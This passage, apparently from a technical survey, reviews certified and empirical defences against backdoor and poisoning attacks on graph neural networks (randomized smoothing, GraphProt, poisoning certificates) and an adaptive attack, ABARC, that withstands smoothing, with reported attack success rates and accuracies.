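The left-hand side is $q$. A finite number of copies gives only an estimate of $p$, so Zhang and colleagues use a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence.

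The guarantee requires $q$ to be above 0.5 even when the vote is unanimous. When each copy keeps 10% of the pairs, $q$ is roughly $0.9^R$, which is 0.53 for a four-node trigger and 0.35 for a five-node one. The guarantee therefore covers triggers of at most four nodes, however large the graph is. Keeping 5% of the pairs would raise the limit to five nodes but leave the model half as many pairs to use in each copy.

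The certified limit on trigger size was below 10% of the average graph size for every test graph, but the triggers in the tests were much larger. On the Twitter graphs, which had 63 nodes on average, Zhang and colleagues used triggers of 13 and 19 nodes, or 20% and 30% of the average. Smoothing lowered the ASR by 39 percentage points for the smaller trigger and by less than one point for the larger. With the smaller trigger, it also lowered accuracy by 2 points. So the 39-point reduction was not guaranteed, and a better attack might have undone it.

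Smoothing also requires a model trained on reduced graphs. Without this training, the attack success rate on Twitter was 97% and accuracy on clean graphs was 43%.

### GraphProt

The proof for SBA covers only edges between existing nodes. *GraphProt* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to triggers that add nodes or change the features and edges of existing ones. It is also for graph classification, and it suits someone who rents a model from an outside company and can only send it graphs and read the answers.

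The defender first clusters the graph's nodes twice, once by their connections and once by their features, and removes the nodes that fall into the smaller cluster both times. The defender then draws several subgraphs, usually five with 20% of the nodes each, and takes a majority vote. Against a GCN with a GTA backdoor, a version that draws nodes from different parts of the graph lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 74–100% to 11–18% on six datasets. Models without a backdoor had an ASR of 9–21% in the same test, so little of the backdoor's effect was left. Accuracy was 1.9 to 5.1 points below that of a clean model.

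The proof applies only to a simpler version that draws nodes at random, and its guarantees are weak. Certified accuracy, the share of graphs that the model provably classifies correctly under any trigger within the limit, was 36.0% on AIDS, a dataset of molecules, and 24.1% on NCI1. The accuracies measured under attack were 56.4% and 40.3%, respectively. About 80% of the molecules in AIDS belong to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would have a certified accuracy of about 80%, because no trigger could change its prediction.

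A typical molecule in the AIDS dataset has about 15 atoms, so each subgraph contains three. If a trigger occupies three of the 15, a random draw of three atoms (with repeats allowed) misses it with probability $(12/15)^3 \approx 0.51$, just enough for a guarantee if the vote is unanimous. With a four-atom trigger, the probability falls to 0.39, which is too low. The model therefore has to classify a molecule from three atoms to be protected against a three-atom trigger. The theorem also assumes that subgraphs are sampled from the original graph, so it does not appear to cover the filtering step, in which a trigger could affect which nodes the defender removes.

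### Certificates against poisoned training data

Both guarantees apply to a model that has already been trained. They ensure that a small trigger won't change the model's answer, but that answer may still be wrong. They also don't limit how much poisoning can affect the model during training.

Other certificates do address training. In Wang and colleagues' summary, these methods train many models and limit how many a given amount of poisoning can influence. Suppose 35 of 50 models vote for class A and 10 for class B. If the attacker controls 12 models, A still wins 23 to 22 at worst, but if the attacker controls 13, A can lose.

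*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) aims for such a guarantee in node as well as graph classification, against an attacker who sees all the training data and may change edges, nodes and features in any way. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) addresses the same problem.

Simple voting would struggle against the number of poisoned nodes that backdoor research allows an attacker. To withstand 565 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, the winning class would need a lead of more than 1,130 votes, even if each poisoned node and its trigger influenced only one model. That would take more than 1,130 models, and with a tenth of the training nodes labelled, each would have about twelve labelled nodes for forty classes. On a connected graph, a single node may also influence several models through its edges.

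### An attack with realistic limits

Smoothing without a certificate is an ordinary defence that an attack can defeat. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, tested an attack called ABARC against it. "Adaptive" in the title means that the trigger differs for each input, not that the attacker knows the defence. The constraints require altered features to stay similar to the originals, within the range of real values, and of the right type, so a word count, for example, can't become negative. For node classification, the attack adds no nodes.

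The table shows the range of attack success rates (ASR, %) across GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE when the defender smooths the predictions by randomly dropping edges and features.

| Dataset | GTA | UGBA | ABARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.4–86.7 | 73.8–85.2 | 99.3–100 |
| CiteSeer | 80.8–89.2 | 72.7–82.0 | 100 |
| Flickr | 84.3–87.4 | 73.1–85.3 | 99.9–100 |

ABARC did slightly better with smoothing than without it against several models. On Cora, its ASR against a GCN rose from 95.9% to 100%. This may have the same cause as SPEAR's gains after edge pruning, since a node that loses neighbours depends more on its own features.

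Dong and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, a method from image classification that looks for a class into which an unusually small change can push every input. It detected neither ABARC nor any of the other node-level attacks, so its failure reflects the limits of Neural Cleanse more than the stealth of ABARC. They did not test edge pruning or outlier detection. The attacker had access to 5% of the dataset, or about 135 nodes on Cora.

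The constraints apply to the numbers, not to what they represent. For example, the atoms in a molecule must have enough electrons for their bonds, and Dong and colleagues report that ABARC cannot satisfy this rule while keeping a high ASR. They suggest checking the training data against such rules. Each kind of graph needs its own check, but an attacker who knows about the molecular check must still produce a valid molecule.
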